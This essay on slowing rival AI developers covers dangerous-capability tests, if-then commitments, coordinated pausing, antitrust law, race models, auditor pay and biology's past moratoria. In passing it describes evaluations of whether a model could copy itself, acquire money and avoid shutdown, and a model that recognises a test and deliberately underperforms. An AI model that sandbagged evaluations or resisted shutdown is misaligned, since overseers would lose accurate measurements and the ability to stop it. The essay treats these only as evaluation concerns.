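# Delaying other developers' dangerous AI by naming dangerous models and agreeing not to build them

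## How naming dangerous models could delay other developers

Frontier developers are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Some of them, and many outside researchers, fear that one of these companies will build a dangerous system, meaning one that could cause a catastrophe, either because someone misuses it (to make a biological weapon, for example) or because it acts against its developers' intentions. A developer that shares this fear can halt its own work but not the work of other developers. One proposal is to test models, publicly name the dangerous ones, and persuade developers to agree in advance what they will not do once a test has shown a danger.

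A developer that stops alone can delay a dangerous system only until the next developer builds one. Suppose that company A would build such a system in March and company B in June. If A stops for good, the delay is three months, or less if A's staff and investors move to B and speed up its work. To get a longer delay, A has to change what B does. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made a similar argument in February 2026 in version 3.0 of its responsible scaling policy (RSP), a published policy that ties the capabilities of a company's models to safeguards. Anthropic argued that if one developer pauses while others carry on without strong protections, the least careful developers set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. It added that this had not happened yet.

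### Barnes's case for tests and standards

Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before she co-founded METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models (AXRP podcast interview, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, 2024). In 2023 she gave a talk on how tests might change what other developers do. The slides (Barnes and Chan, 2023, *Safety evaluations and standards for AI*) start from an imagined catastrophe and work back to why somebody built the system that caused it. Barnes thought it unlikely that the builders wanted the result. More probably, they either wrongly believed the system was safe, or knew it was risky but expected someone else to do something dangerous anyway, so that holding back would gain nothing. Both reasons can apply within the same company.

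If a trusted test can show whether a model or a planned training run could cause a catastrophe, developers can avoid unknowingly building a dangerous model. Reducing the fear that rivals will build one first also requires what Barnes called a standard, an agreement that once a model reaches a specified test result, its developer will put specified protections in place before going further. A company that has seen its rivals sign the same standard has less reason for that fear.

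Barnes proposed writing the tests by identifying the most plausible ways the next generation of models could cause a catastrophe, working out what a model would have to be able to do in each case, and setting a test of those abilities with a pass mark. A model that falls below the mark cannot yet cause a catastrophe in that way. Her group began by testing whether a model could copy itself, acquire money and avoid shutdown, because most of the other ways she considered seemed to need the same core skills.

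Tests of this kind are expensive and partly subjective because people must play the part of the outside world and judge whether the model succeeded. Barnes argued in the slides that a company spending $100 million or more on training should spend over 1 percent of that on evaluation. Subjectivity is the harder problem for a standard, since a company will not stop work because an auditor it suspects of bias says it should. Barnes proposed detailed written instructions that leave the auditor little discretion, though she admitted that some would remain.

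Barnes and Chan hoped for a delay of about one year, at a time when models have become very capable. Researchers could use that year to study such models or use the models to help work out how to control later ones. Barnes did not expect to postpone dangerous systems indefinitely, and she acknowledged that she did not know exactly which mechanism would cause the delay.

### Evaluations, thresholds and if-then commitments

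A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could contribute to a catastrophe. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, recommends measuring how much risk the model adds beyond the tools an attacker already has. This means identifying which obstacle the model removes and how much it changes the speed, scale or expertise required. A model that repeats what any textbook contains may score well on a biology exam but add little risk.

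A capability threshold is a level of ability, set in advance, at which a developer has said it will act. In *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security*, METR's policy director described choosing thresholds as each company asking which abilities it could see in its models that it would be unprepared to handle safely today.

An if-then commitment combines naming dangerous models with agreeing not to build them. The developer promises to have specified safeguards in place if a model reaches a capability threshold, or else to delay its work. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, gave an example in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. His threshold is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 percent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical, biological, radiological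 or nuclear weapon. He pictures someone with a college education, around $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise.

A company whose model reaches that point may offer it to users only if a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. If the company can't do both, it should not deploy the model or even keep it. In practice this probably means pausing development at the first warning signs. Karnofsky suggested that companies leave a buffer by acting when tests show that a model is near the threshold.

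### Five links between a test and a delay

For a named danger to move another developer's date in the way Barnes hoped, five things have to happen:

1. Someone tests a model and finds the danger.
2. Other developers believe the finding.
3. Those developers have already agreed what follows from it.
4. They comply.
5. Developers outside the agreement do not fill the gap.

If each of the five links had an 80 percent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones had held, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The 80 percent figure is invented, but the example shows that a plan can be more likely to fail than succeed even when each step is likely to work.

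Dangerous models are hard to identify because a test gives only a lower bound on what a model can do, as *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains. A model that correctly answers 60 percent of a standard set of cybersecurity questions will probably do about as well on similar questions from the same set. Its performance in a real attack is much less certain and could be significantly better than in the test.

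Barnes described a worse possibility in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A model that reasons at length before answering might recognise the test and deliberately do a mediocre job, so the tester couldn't tell from the score whether the model was weak or dangerous. She didn't think this likely of the models she was discussing, but a test gives little reassurance if it fails precisely when a model is dangerous. She also wanted companies to evaluate their existing models before starting the next big training run. Once a run ends, the company has a model that thieves can steal, that its own staff want to use, and that cost too much to set aside easily. A warning then comes too late to delay that model, though it may still delay a successor or a rival's version.

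Other developers may also not believe that a named model is dangerous. Karnofsky (2026), who was by then working on Anthropic's policy, described in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* a "grey zone" in which a company can show convincingly neither that a risk is low nor that it is high. Anthropic had tightened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the relevant risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable effort that included a randomised controlled trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. During such a period, there is nothing to change a sceptical rival's mind. Karnofsky expected that a company which stopped alone would mostly look as if it were crying wolf.

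Companies have to make the agreement before any model is found to be dangerous, while none of them knows for certain whose model will reach the threshold first. Once a model has reached it, its developer stands to lose a product and has a strong reason to dispute the terms. The agreement also has to define the test, the threshold score and what happens when a model reaches it, precisely enough that no developer can later claim its model fell just short.

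Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment primer warns that voluntary promises will not, in the long run, keep companies from racing toward large commercial opportunities. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* went further, arguing that a company that can change its promise at any time has not committed to anything. Karnofsky's reply to such criticism is that embarrassment has some force, since a company that has publicly tied a safeguard to safety will work hard to have it ready. That may well get safeguards built, but it gives a rival less assurance that other companies will still hold back when doing so puts them at a serious disadvantage.

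Developers that don't sign the agreement remain a problem. A capability gets cheaper to produce over time, so more developers can reach it, and a smaller share of them will have signed. As protection, Karnofsky suggests an escape clause that lets a developer drop its commitment if a rival that hasn't made it is about to overtake. This makes signing safer for careful companies, but it also lets one fast outsider release every signatory at once, so the agreement lasts only as long as the signatories stay ahead. Outsiders could also get a signatory's model without training their own, by stealing the weights.

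### Four routes to the other actor

In the simplest case, a developer learns that a model like the one it plans to build would be dangerous, and changes its plan out of self-interest. This requires no agreement between developers, but the developer has to accept that a finding about someone else's model applies to its own.

Barnes's standard could delay other developers by reducing the pressure to race. A developer slows down because it has reason to think its rivals will too. To have that reason, it needs some way to check on them, which is why Barnes spent so much effort on concrete tests and on trust in auditors.

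Government rules can bind developers who would never have volunteered. Karnofsky says company policies were always more important as a testbed for regulation, and that a substantial voluntary pause was never one of their core goals. In his 2024 timetable, companies and other institutions would publish commitments for a year or two, followed by formal standards and outside audits, and then laws based on what had proved workable. This has partly happened. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, counts 11 other companies that followed Anthropic in adopting such frameworks, and traces the frameworks' influence on laws in California, New York and the European Union. But a law that requires a company to publish a framework may not delay its AI development.

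Finally, a developer can give others less to copy by withholding research, guarding its models' weights, and not releasing them to the public. The weights matter because, according to the Carnegie Endowment primer, anyone who has them may be able to undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous requests. This is the only one of these routes that a single developer can take without anyone else's consent.

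Naming a danger can also work against this last route. Barnes and Chan listed ways their own testing might speed others up. It could alert people to what models can do and spread techniques for getting more out of them, and developers might perversely treat a danger score as a target to beat. Their precautions were an oversight board, information security and not publishing. But a rival that doubts a finding will want to see the evidence, and evidence good enough to persuade the rival may also show it how to get the same result. I know of no general way to do the first without risking the second, though a trusted intermediary that sees the details and publishes only the verdict is a partial solution.

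### Three kinds of developer

Which routes matter depends on why the other developer is going ahead. If it does not see the danger in its own plans, correcting that mistake can influence it, and may be enough to delay it if the evidence is good.

A pressured developer sees the danger and would stop if its rivals did. More evidence of the danger does little to persuade it to stop and could even do harm, since news that a competitor's model has reached a dangerous level also shows that the competitor is ahead. The developer needs assurance that its rivals will stop too, either from an agreement it can check or from a law that binds everyone.

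Neither persuasion nor mutual assurance will stop a developer that accepts the risk or rejects the evidence. Government rules can stop such a developer if it works where a government is willing to enforce them. Having less to copy can slow a developer that depends on the work of others, but it has no effect on one that is already in the lead.

Barnes's 2023 argument covers developers who are mistaken about the danger or feel pressured to compete. Karnofsky thinks enough developers fall outside these groups to determine the outcome. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, recorded in July 2025, he rejected the common view of the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would prefer that all hold back but each gains by going ahead. He said too many developers don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and some may be content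 to accept a 10 percent chance of destroying the world for a 10 percent chance of building the most successful business in history. He said these developers would welcome Anthropic's withdrawal and find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shared his worries left the field, he expected AI development to slow only slightly, mostly because fewer people would be working on it.

This is an insider's judgement, and he offered no measurements to support it. It also suits his employer, which would otherwise find it harder to justify staying in the race, and his wife co-founded the company. The claim may still be right, but outsiders will struggle to check it, because a pressured developer and one that accepts the risk behave alike while the race continues. Outsiders could tell them apart only if someone offered them an agreement that their rivals had credibly joined.

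### Why a company would sign, and when the cost arrives

Barnes and Chan described conditional commitments as a "free lunch" for companies. No company wants to cause a catastrophe, and one that does not expect its models to reach the threshold soon gives up very little by promising to act if they do. People who disagree about how close the danger is can therefore sign the same text. Those who think it is imminent expect the text to require real safeguards before long, and the others expect to do little more than run some tests. Barnes also expected pressure from employees, customers and the public to help, and thought it would become harder to argue against having any standard at all.

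The weakness of a conditional agreement is that a company doesn't have to give anything up until the condition is met. If it signed because it thought the threshold was distant, its signature doesn't show rivals what it would give up on reaching that threshold. By then it may also have a finished model, customers waiting for it and competitors close behind.

Anthropic met a version of this problem before it reached its higher thresholds. Karnofsky wrote that its leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing them within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the expected protections ready by then without pausing, potentially for years, or accepting restrictions with a similar effect. He thought that was a bad idea for a company acting alone, and Anthropic rewrote the policy. He also reported that the prospect of a pause or similar restrictions had put distorting pressure on the company's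 risk assessments. So a demanding promise can be hard to keep, and it can also bias the judgment of whether a model has crossed a threshold, because the people making that judgment know what the company would have to do if it had.

### Why counterfactual delay is hard to observe

Counterfactual delay is T₁ − T₀, where T₁ is the date a developer builds a system and T₀ is the date it would have built the system if nobody had named the danger. Observers may learn T₁, but they can only estimate T₀. The delay is negative if naming the danger led the developer to build the system sooner.

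The length of a halt is a poor measure of how much it delays dangerous AI. A developer that stops for a month may make up the time with more computing power, or may have needed the month for repairs anyway. A unilateral pause, in which one developer halts whether or not others do, can delay that developer for a long time without delaying any of its rivals.

Plans written before the warning give some idea of T₀, as does the progress of similar developers that the warning did not reach. Both are unreliable evidence, because companies miss their planned dates for lack of chips, money or working code, and because a public warning affects most developers in a small industry whose members watch one another closely. What the developer stopped doing also matters. Barnes's worry about models that companies use only internally applies here, because a company that keeps a model from the public while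 using it to build the next one has delayed a product launch but perhaps nothing else.

Since T₀ stays out of sight, the same questions have to be put to every case:

- Who named the danger, and which danger was it?
- Who had agreed to act on such a finding?
- Who stopped, and what did they stop doing?
- For how long?
- What did other developers do in the meantime?

Showing that a warning caused a delay that would not have happened otherwise requires answering the last question in particular. Another developer must have changed its plans, and the timing and reason for the change must connect it to the warning.

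## The coordinated pausing proposal and how much delay it could buy

An if-then commitment binds only the developer whose own model crosses a capability threshold, so a rival with a similar model a few months behind can carry on. To close this gap, Alaga and Schuett of GovAI proposed in *Coordinated pausing* (2023) that when one company's model fails a dangerous capability evaluation, the other frontier developers pause as well. The group that later became METR had by then tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude without finding such capabilities, so the proposal addressed a situation that had not yet happened.

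### From a failed test to a shared pause

The scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors run dangerous capability evaluations on frontier models.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause work on their own similar models.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and adds safeguards, perhaps with an auditor's help.
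5. Developers resume only when the model reaches a safety threshold.

Besides pausing training in steps 2 and 3, developers would stop deploying similar models, restrict access to those already in use, and stop publishing related research. Developers cannot restrict access to a model once outsiders have downloaded its weights, so participants could not release the weights of frontier models at all. Alaga and Schuett were less sure whether developers should also stop doing the related research.

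Each new finding of danger starts a pause, whereas an open letter earlier in 2023 had demanded a general moratorium on large AI experiments. The idea had some expert support. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 98 percent agreed at least somewhat that companies should run these evaluations, and 93 percent that companies should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But the statement about pausing did not mention doing so because of a competitor's model, which is harder to ask of a company.

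Alaga and Schuett left two definitions open. They did not say what score counts as failing, only that the bar for failing should be high, because a pause is so intrusive, but not so high that dangerous models pass. They also did not define a "similar" model, though they suggested comparing architecture, size, training data or computing power. A company told to stop because of someone else's result will argue that its own model is different. Under a narrow definition it will often be right, but a broad definition would make the pause stop a lot of harmless work.

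Restarting is difficult too. Alaga and Schuett thought the safety threshold for resuming should perhaps be higher than the one that triggered the pause, with more demanding and more varied tests. Without a rule, the other developers will probably want to resume before the company whose model failed does. They may also have kept improving their methods on small models during the pause. Once they can use large amounts of computing power again, those improvements could add up to a sudden jump in capability, so a six-month pause could delay the next dangerous system by much less than six months. Safety research during the pause can have the same effect, since some techniques for making models safer also make them more capable.

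### Who triggers the pause and who enforces it

Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme. In all of them, a failed test triggers the pause, but they differ in who runs the test, who tells the other developers and who makes them stop.

| Version | Who runs the tests | How others learn of a failure | Who enforces the pause | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, outside testers or both | Published results | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
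| Pausing agreement | An outside auditor | The developer tells the other signatories | The signatories, through contractual penalties | The signatories together |
| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all developers | The auditor tells them | The auditor | The auditor |
| Legal duty | An outside auditor | A regulator tells them | The regulator, with fines | The regulator |

Voluntary pausing is the easiest version to start and the weakest. A developer that writes and runs its own tests can, deliberately or not, choose ones its models will pass. It may also prefer not to publish a bad result. Alaga and Schuett prefer any of the other versions to this one.

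A pausing agreement adds a contract, with independent arbitrators to settle disputes. But courts rarely force a company to do what it promised if it can pay damages instead, so a developer could treat the penalty as the price of continuing. Alaga and Schuett suggest tying penalties to revenue and making them large enough to deter this. They also suggest that cloud companies write pauses into their terms of service and withhold computing power from a developer that ignores one, though this only works on developers who rent their computers.

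They thought the mutual auditor came closest to being both worthwhile and something companies might accept. One body would apply the same tests to every developer, and its contracts would allow it to tell the others when a model fails. It would need a great deal of trust, because a single judgment could cost its clients billions of dollars. If developers used several auditors instead, a company might try to trigger a pause dishonestly, either to catch up with its competitors or to keep them behind. Open testing procedures and protection for whistleblowers would make this riskier.

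The auditor also has to know that the model it tested is the one the public gets. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4 showed that the tested version differed from the released one. Auditors could compare a digital fingerprint of the weights before and after release, but developers keep updating their models, and each update may require a new test.

Only the legal duty to pause would bind a developer that would never volunteer. Alaga and Schuett wanted this duty eventually, but they expected legislators to be slow, companies to lobby for weaker rules, and regulators to be pressured to be lenient. The duty also avoids a problem that affects any agreement between competitors.

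### The competition-law problem

Companies may not simply agree with competitors to produce less. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Article 101(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (EU) similarly forbids agreements that restrict competition. A pausing agreement is, on its face, a promise between competitors to hold back their products.

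*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that American courts judge such agreements in one of two ways. If the agreement only restricts output, it is illegal "per se", whatever its effect. If the restriction accompanies a legitimate joint project, the court applies the "rule of reason" and weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. The choice between these tests would probably decide the case, because a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement that is judged illegal per se. Companies that fund safety research together while each sets its own timetable are in a much better position than companies that agree to slow down, and step 3 of coordinated pausing looks like an agreement to slow down.

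The issue reached a court in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for frontier developers to slow down together and asked the US government for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Within a week, four subscribers to the companies' chatbots had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google over an alleged agreement to slow development. The plaintiffs object only to companies agreeing to slow down, not to a company doing so by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The suit was still a proposed class action in mid-November, when a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*).

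Alaga and Schuett, who said they were not competition lawyers, suggested several precautions. Each developer could promise to pause without discussing the promise with the others. When a developer notified others of a failed test, it could leave out any plan to pause. Developers could also pass information through an auditor, and avoid exchanging commercial secrets or retaliating against companies that stay out.

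Separate promises are legally safer, but they give up much of the assurance that an agreement is meant to provide. Using a mutual auditor may not entirely remove the legal risk either. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the Supreme Court found a conspiracy among film distributors that had each dealt with the same cinema operator, because each knew that the others had received the same proposal. A developer would probably sign with a mutual auditor only if its main competitors were signing too, and a plaintiff could cite that as evidence of a conspiracy.

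Officials have been more relaxed about sharing information than about coordinating speed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety and offered to meet with any frontier lab that had a concern. He alluded to a 2014 statement in which the US antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. A warning that a model has a dangerous capability could fit that precedent fairly well, but the statement may not settle whether developers can coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. So developers may well be allowed to tell each other about a failed test, but it remains doubtful that they could lawfully agree to pause.

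The companies are divided in the same way. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, thought the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But by early October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

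In 2023, Alaga and Schuett raised the possibility of a narrow antitrust exemption. They pointed to Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which can protect companies from antitrust liability when they cooperate under that act, and which the US government had used during the COVID-19 pandemic. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was hostile to the 2026 requests. Speaking for himself, he said that companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted protection from new competitors. His suspicion is reasonable, since the companies best placed to agree on a pause are also those that would most like to keep newcomers out.

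Most of the antitrust specialists who answered a question for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption too, but many wanted guidance from the agencies. The Justice Department can give guidance through a business review letter, which tells a company in advance how the department views a specific plan. General guidance is currently scarce. The newsletter article *The “Safety” Cartel* recounts that the agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and had not replaced them after a consultation that closed in May 2026.

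Specialists disagree about whether antitrust law lets safety count in a pause's favour. One of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's respondents thought a 1978 Supreme Court decision about professional engineers arguably prevents agencies from weighing other kinds of benefit against a loss of competition. But Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and competition, and that the law protects them as restrictions serving a legitimate purpose.

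Agreeing on safeguards can also be risky. Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhaust technology agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion for it. An agreement between AI developers would be safer if it set a minimum and left each company free to do more.

A law ordering developers to pause would not depend on an agreement between them, so this version of the scheme is the least likely to breach competition law, but it also takes the longest to set up.

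### An illustrative calculation of the delay

Suppose that company A finds a danger in its own model and stops. Three other companies, B, C and D, would otherwise build a dangerous system in months 12, 15 and 18 (all numbers in this example are invented). B and C have signed a pausing agreement and wait until month 30, but D has not signed.

Without the agreement, the first dangerous system appears in month 12. With it, the first one appears in month 18, when D finishes. The gain is therefore six months:

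gain = min(30, 18) − 12 = 6

The gain depends entirely on when D finishes. If B and C held off until month 60, the gain would still be six months. If D signed and held off until month 30 as well, the gain would rise to 18 months. If another outsider, E, were due to finish in month 13, the gain would fall to one month. Once the signatories have agreed to wait longer than the fastest outsider needs, signing up that outsider adds more delay than extending the pause.

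The agreement may also change D's date. If D relies on what B releases, such as methods or model weights, D might finish three months later without them. If the publicity persuades D that the technology is within reach, or attracts investors, D might finish four months sooner.

| What happens | First dangerous system | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else pauses | Month 12 | 0 months |
| B and C hold | Month 18 | 6 months |
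| B and C hold, and D loses 3 months without B's releases | Month 21 | 9 months |
| B and C hold, but publicity brings D forward by 4 months | Month 14 | 2 months |
| B holds and C does not | Month 15 | 3 months |
| C holds and B does not | Month 12 | 0 months |

None of this happens unless the test finds the danger and the signatories keep their word. Suppose that the test has a 0.7 chance of catching the danger and that, if it does, there is a 0.5 chance that B and C both comply. To keep the sum simple, either both comply or neither does. The expected gain in the six-month case is then

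0.7 × 0.5 × 6 = 2.1 months.

On the same assumptions, the expected delay is about 3.2 months if D depends on B's releases and 0.7 months if publicity speeds D up. Barnes and Chan hoped for about a year. For the expected delay to reach a year at these odds, a successful agreement would have to gain about 34 months.

Publicity can do harm even when the signatories break their promises. If the warning led D to finish eight months sooner, in month 10, the first dangerous system would arrive two months earlier than without the test, whatever B and C did. The test has a 0.7 chance of producing such a warning, so the expected loss is 1.4 months.

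The burden also falls unevenly. B gives up 18 months and C gives up 15 to delay the first dangerous system by six months. After month 18, their restraint no longer delays that first system, which helps explain why companies want escape clauses. Holding back may still be worthwhile, since a second dangerous system can add to the danger, but a company that D has overtaken will find this harder to explain to its investors.

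### Racing to the precipice

The calculation takes each company's speed as given. In practice, a developer can go faster by taking fewer precautions, and its temptation to do so may depend on what it knows about its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of this choice.

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. The team then chooses a safety level s between 0, meaning no precautions, and 1, meaning complete safety. Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

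A team receives 1 if it wins and its system succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster. When μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing its own choice alone. Take the case in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of letting a rival win is worth se, so the team gains εse/μ. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. As it had a 1/n chance of winning, this costs ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

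s = μ/(en),

or at complete safety if that formula gives more than 1. More teams and more enmity both lead to fewer precautions.

If each team knows only its own capability x, the equilibrium is s = x/(en − e + 1), again with a maximum of 1. Weak teams take the most risk because they need to take it to have a chance of winning. If everyone's capability is public, the leader chooses s = Δ/e, up to 1, where Δ is its capability advantage over the team in second place. The leader therefore takes more risk when the race is closer.

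The paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for some sample values:

| Example | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1, μ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, μ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In the first example, two teams that know nothing about their capabilities take full precautions. The risk rises to a third when each team knows its own capability, and rises further when each also knows the other's. In the last example, however, where enmity is low and skill counts for little, making every capability public is safer than letting each team know only its own. The risk is still lowest when neither team knows any capability, including its own.

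This looks bad for a plan that depends on publishing what models can do, because a test showing that two companies are almost level gives each a reason to cut corners on safety. But the race model doesn't let teams watch each other, change course after their first choice, or agree on a pause. Armstrong and colleagues suggested that trust between teams might let them agree to leave the equilibrium when the race is especially dangerous, which is roughly what a pausing agreement attempts.

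### Information about danger

Capability is the only thing teams may not know in the model. They always know that a safety level of s means a disaster with probability 1 − s. The paper's result is therefore about information on who is ahead, whereas a dangerous capability evaluation is supposed to show developers how dangerous the technology is.

A small change to the model, which is not in the paper, allows a rough test. Let the chance of disaster be d(1 − s), where d is the danger of building the system with no precautions. Take two teams with e = 1 and μ = 1.5, neither of which knows any capability. The same balancing of gain against cost now gives

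s = 1.75 − 1/d,

for values of d between about 0.57 and 1. Below that range the teams take no precautions.

Suppose d is 1, but both teams think it is 0.8. Each chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. If a test convinces both teams that d is 1, they raise their safety to 0.75 and the chance of disaster falls to 25 percent. So the paper's result does not apply to news that the danger is greater than teams thought, at least when every team believes it.

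If the test convinces only one team, that team raises its safety level to about 0.67 while the other stays at 0.5. The safer team is then less likely to win, and the chance of disaster falls only to about 43 percent. Most of the benefit comes from persuading the second team, so step 2 of Alaga and Schuett's scheme achieves rather little without step 3.

Good news has the opposite effect. Suppose that d is really 0.8 and both teams fear it is 1. They choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. When they learn the true value of d, they lower their safety level to 0.5 and the chance of disaster doubles to 40 percent. The size of this effect depends on the simple formula, and real companies may not relax so much. But a testing programme produces passes as well as failures, and even a correct pass can encourage developers to take fewer precautions. Alaga and Schuett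 considered a related worry, that their scheme might create a false sense of security, and thought it overblown because few people would rely on the scheme alone.

Real test results also mix the two kinds of information, because a warning about a named company's model reveals that company's progress to its rivals. An auditor could describe the danger without naming the company, but rivals might guess which one it was once it stopped work, and they would have less evidence for judging the finding.

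### Enforcing promises and paying auditors

Game theory can also show when a company that has promised to pause will keep its word. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two companies each get 3 if both hold back. If only one breaks its promise, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both break their promises, each gets 1. A company therefore gains 1 by breaking its promise whatever the other does, so without a penalty both do so and end up worse off than if both had held back.

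A fine with an expected cost of more than 1 reverses this. If the chance of detecting a breach is one in two, the fine itself has to be more than 2, and if the chance is one in ten, it has to be more than 10. Weak monitoring therefore requires very large fines, which companies are unlikely to agree to in a contract. The fine also does nothing about a company that prefers racing to a shared pause, as Karnofsky believes many do, because such a company will not sign.

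The chance of detection depends largely on the auditor, and good auditing of frontier models is expensive. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) models how a government might pay for it. In the model, auditors first decide whether to invest in good tools and staff. Companies see this choice and then decide whether to develop AI safely. Some companies are always safe, some never are, and others are safe only when they face a good auditor. Unsafe companies have to slow down if an auditor catches them.

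The government in the model wants good auditors but cannot tell them from bad ones. If it pays every auditor the same amount, bad auditing remains more profitable because it costs less. If it instead pays auditors for each unsafe company they catch, a good auditor earns nothing when its presence is enough to make companies behave. Auditors then stop investing in good auditing, and companies have less reason to be safe. Bova et al. call payments for catching unsafe companies "Adversarial Incentives" and warn that governments could easily adopt them by mistake.

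They recommend paying auditors unless evidence emerges that an auditor missed unsafe behaviour it should have found. That way, an auditor still gets paid if it deters its clients from taking risks. This works only if the government can discover what auditors missed, so it needs considerable expertise of its own.

A mutual auditor could face the same problem. If it earned a bonus for every model that failed, it would lose money when developers became more careful, so it would have a reason to fail models on doubtful grounds. If developers paid it and could replace it, it would have a reason to pass models that ought to fail. Paying the auditor the same fee whatever its verdict, and taking the fee back if a model it passed later proves dangerous, avoids both problems, but the penalty applies only after a dangerous model has passed the audit.

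Auditing can also slow companies down when the risk is low, which Bova et al. call overregulation. They found that careful design could reduce this with little effect on safety. But their main model has 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. When they reduced the number of companies to about ten, which is closer to the number at the frontier, paying auditors helped less.

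## Three agreements by biologists to hold back dangerous work

Coordinated pausing was untested when Alaga and Schuett proposed it, but biologists had already made comparable agreements. In 1974 they put off certain experiments that combine genes from different organisms. In 2012 they paused work on more contagious bird flu, and in 2015 they declared it too early to create babies with edited genes. Biologists followed the first two agreements while they were in force, but one scientist broke the third within three years.

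### Recombinant DNA: one laboratory stops

Recombinant DNA combines genetic material from different organisms. Scientists can put it into bacteria, which copy it as they multiply. In the summer of 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory that she planned to put genes from a tumour virus, SV40, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, feared that bacteria carrying a cancer-causing gene might spread among people and urged Berg to stop the experiment. As the historian Doogab Yi (2025) recounts in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, Berg at first saw no real danger, but Mertz dropped her plan. Berg held off too, because he could not be certain that he and his staff were safe.

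This unilateral pause did little to hold back the field. Mertz then made a discovery that greatly simplified joining DNA. By the summer of 1973, Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had put antibiotic-resistance genes into *E. coli*, and John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had worked with them to copy frog DNA in bacteria. Within two years, other scientists were using the general method that Mertz had decided not to use on SV40, and her own laboratory's findings had helped them do it.

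### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar meeting

The 1973 results alarmed scientists at a conference that summer, who asked the US National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Berg chaired the committee that replied. In July 1974 Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists throughout the world, in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or an ability to make toxins, that they lacked. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. Cohen and Boyer, who had most to gain from carrying on, were among the eleven who signed.

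The signatories feared an accidental release, and they admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They acted without the first of the five links between a test and a delay, because no experiment had found anything dangerous. They wanted scientists to wait until someone had evaluated the hazards or found a way to contain them, whereas an if-then commitment lets a developer continue until a test finds a dangerous capability.

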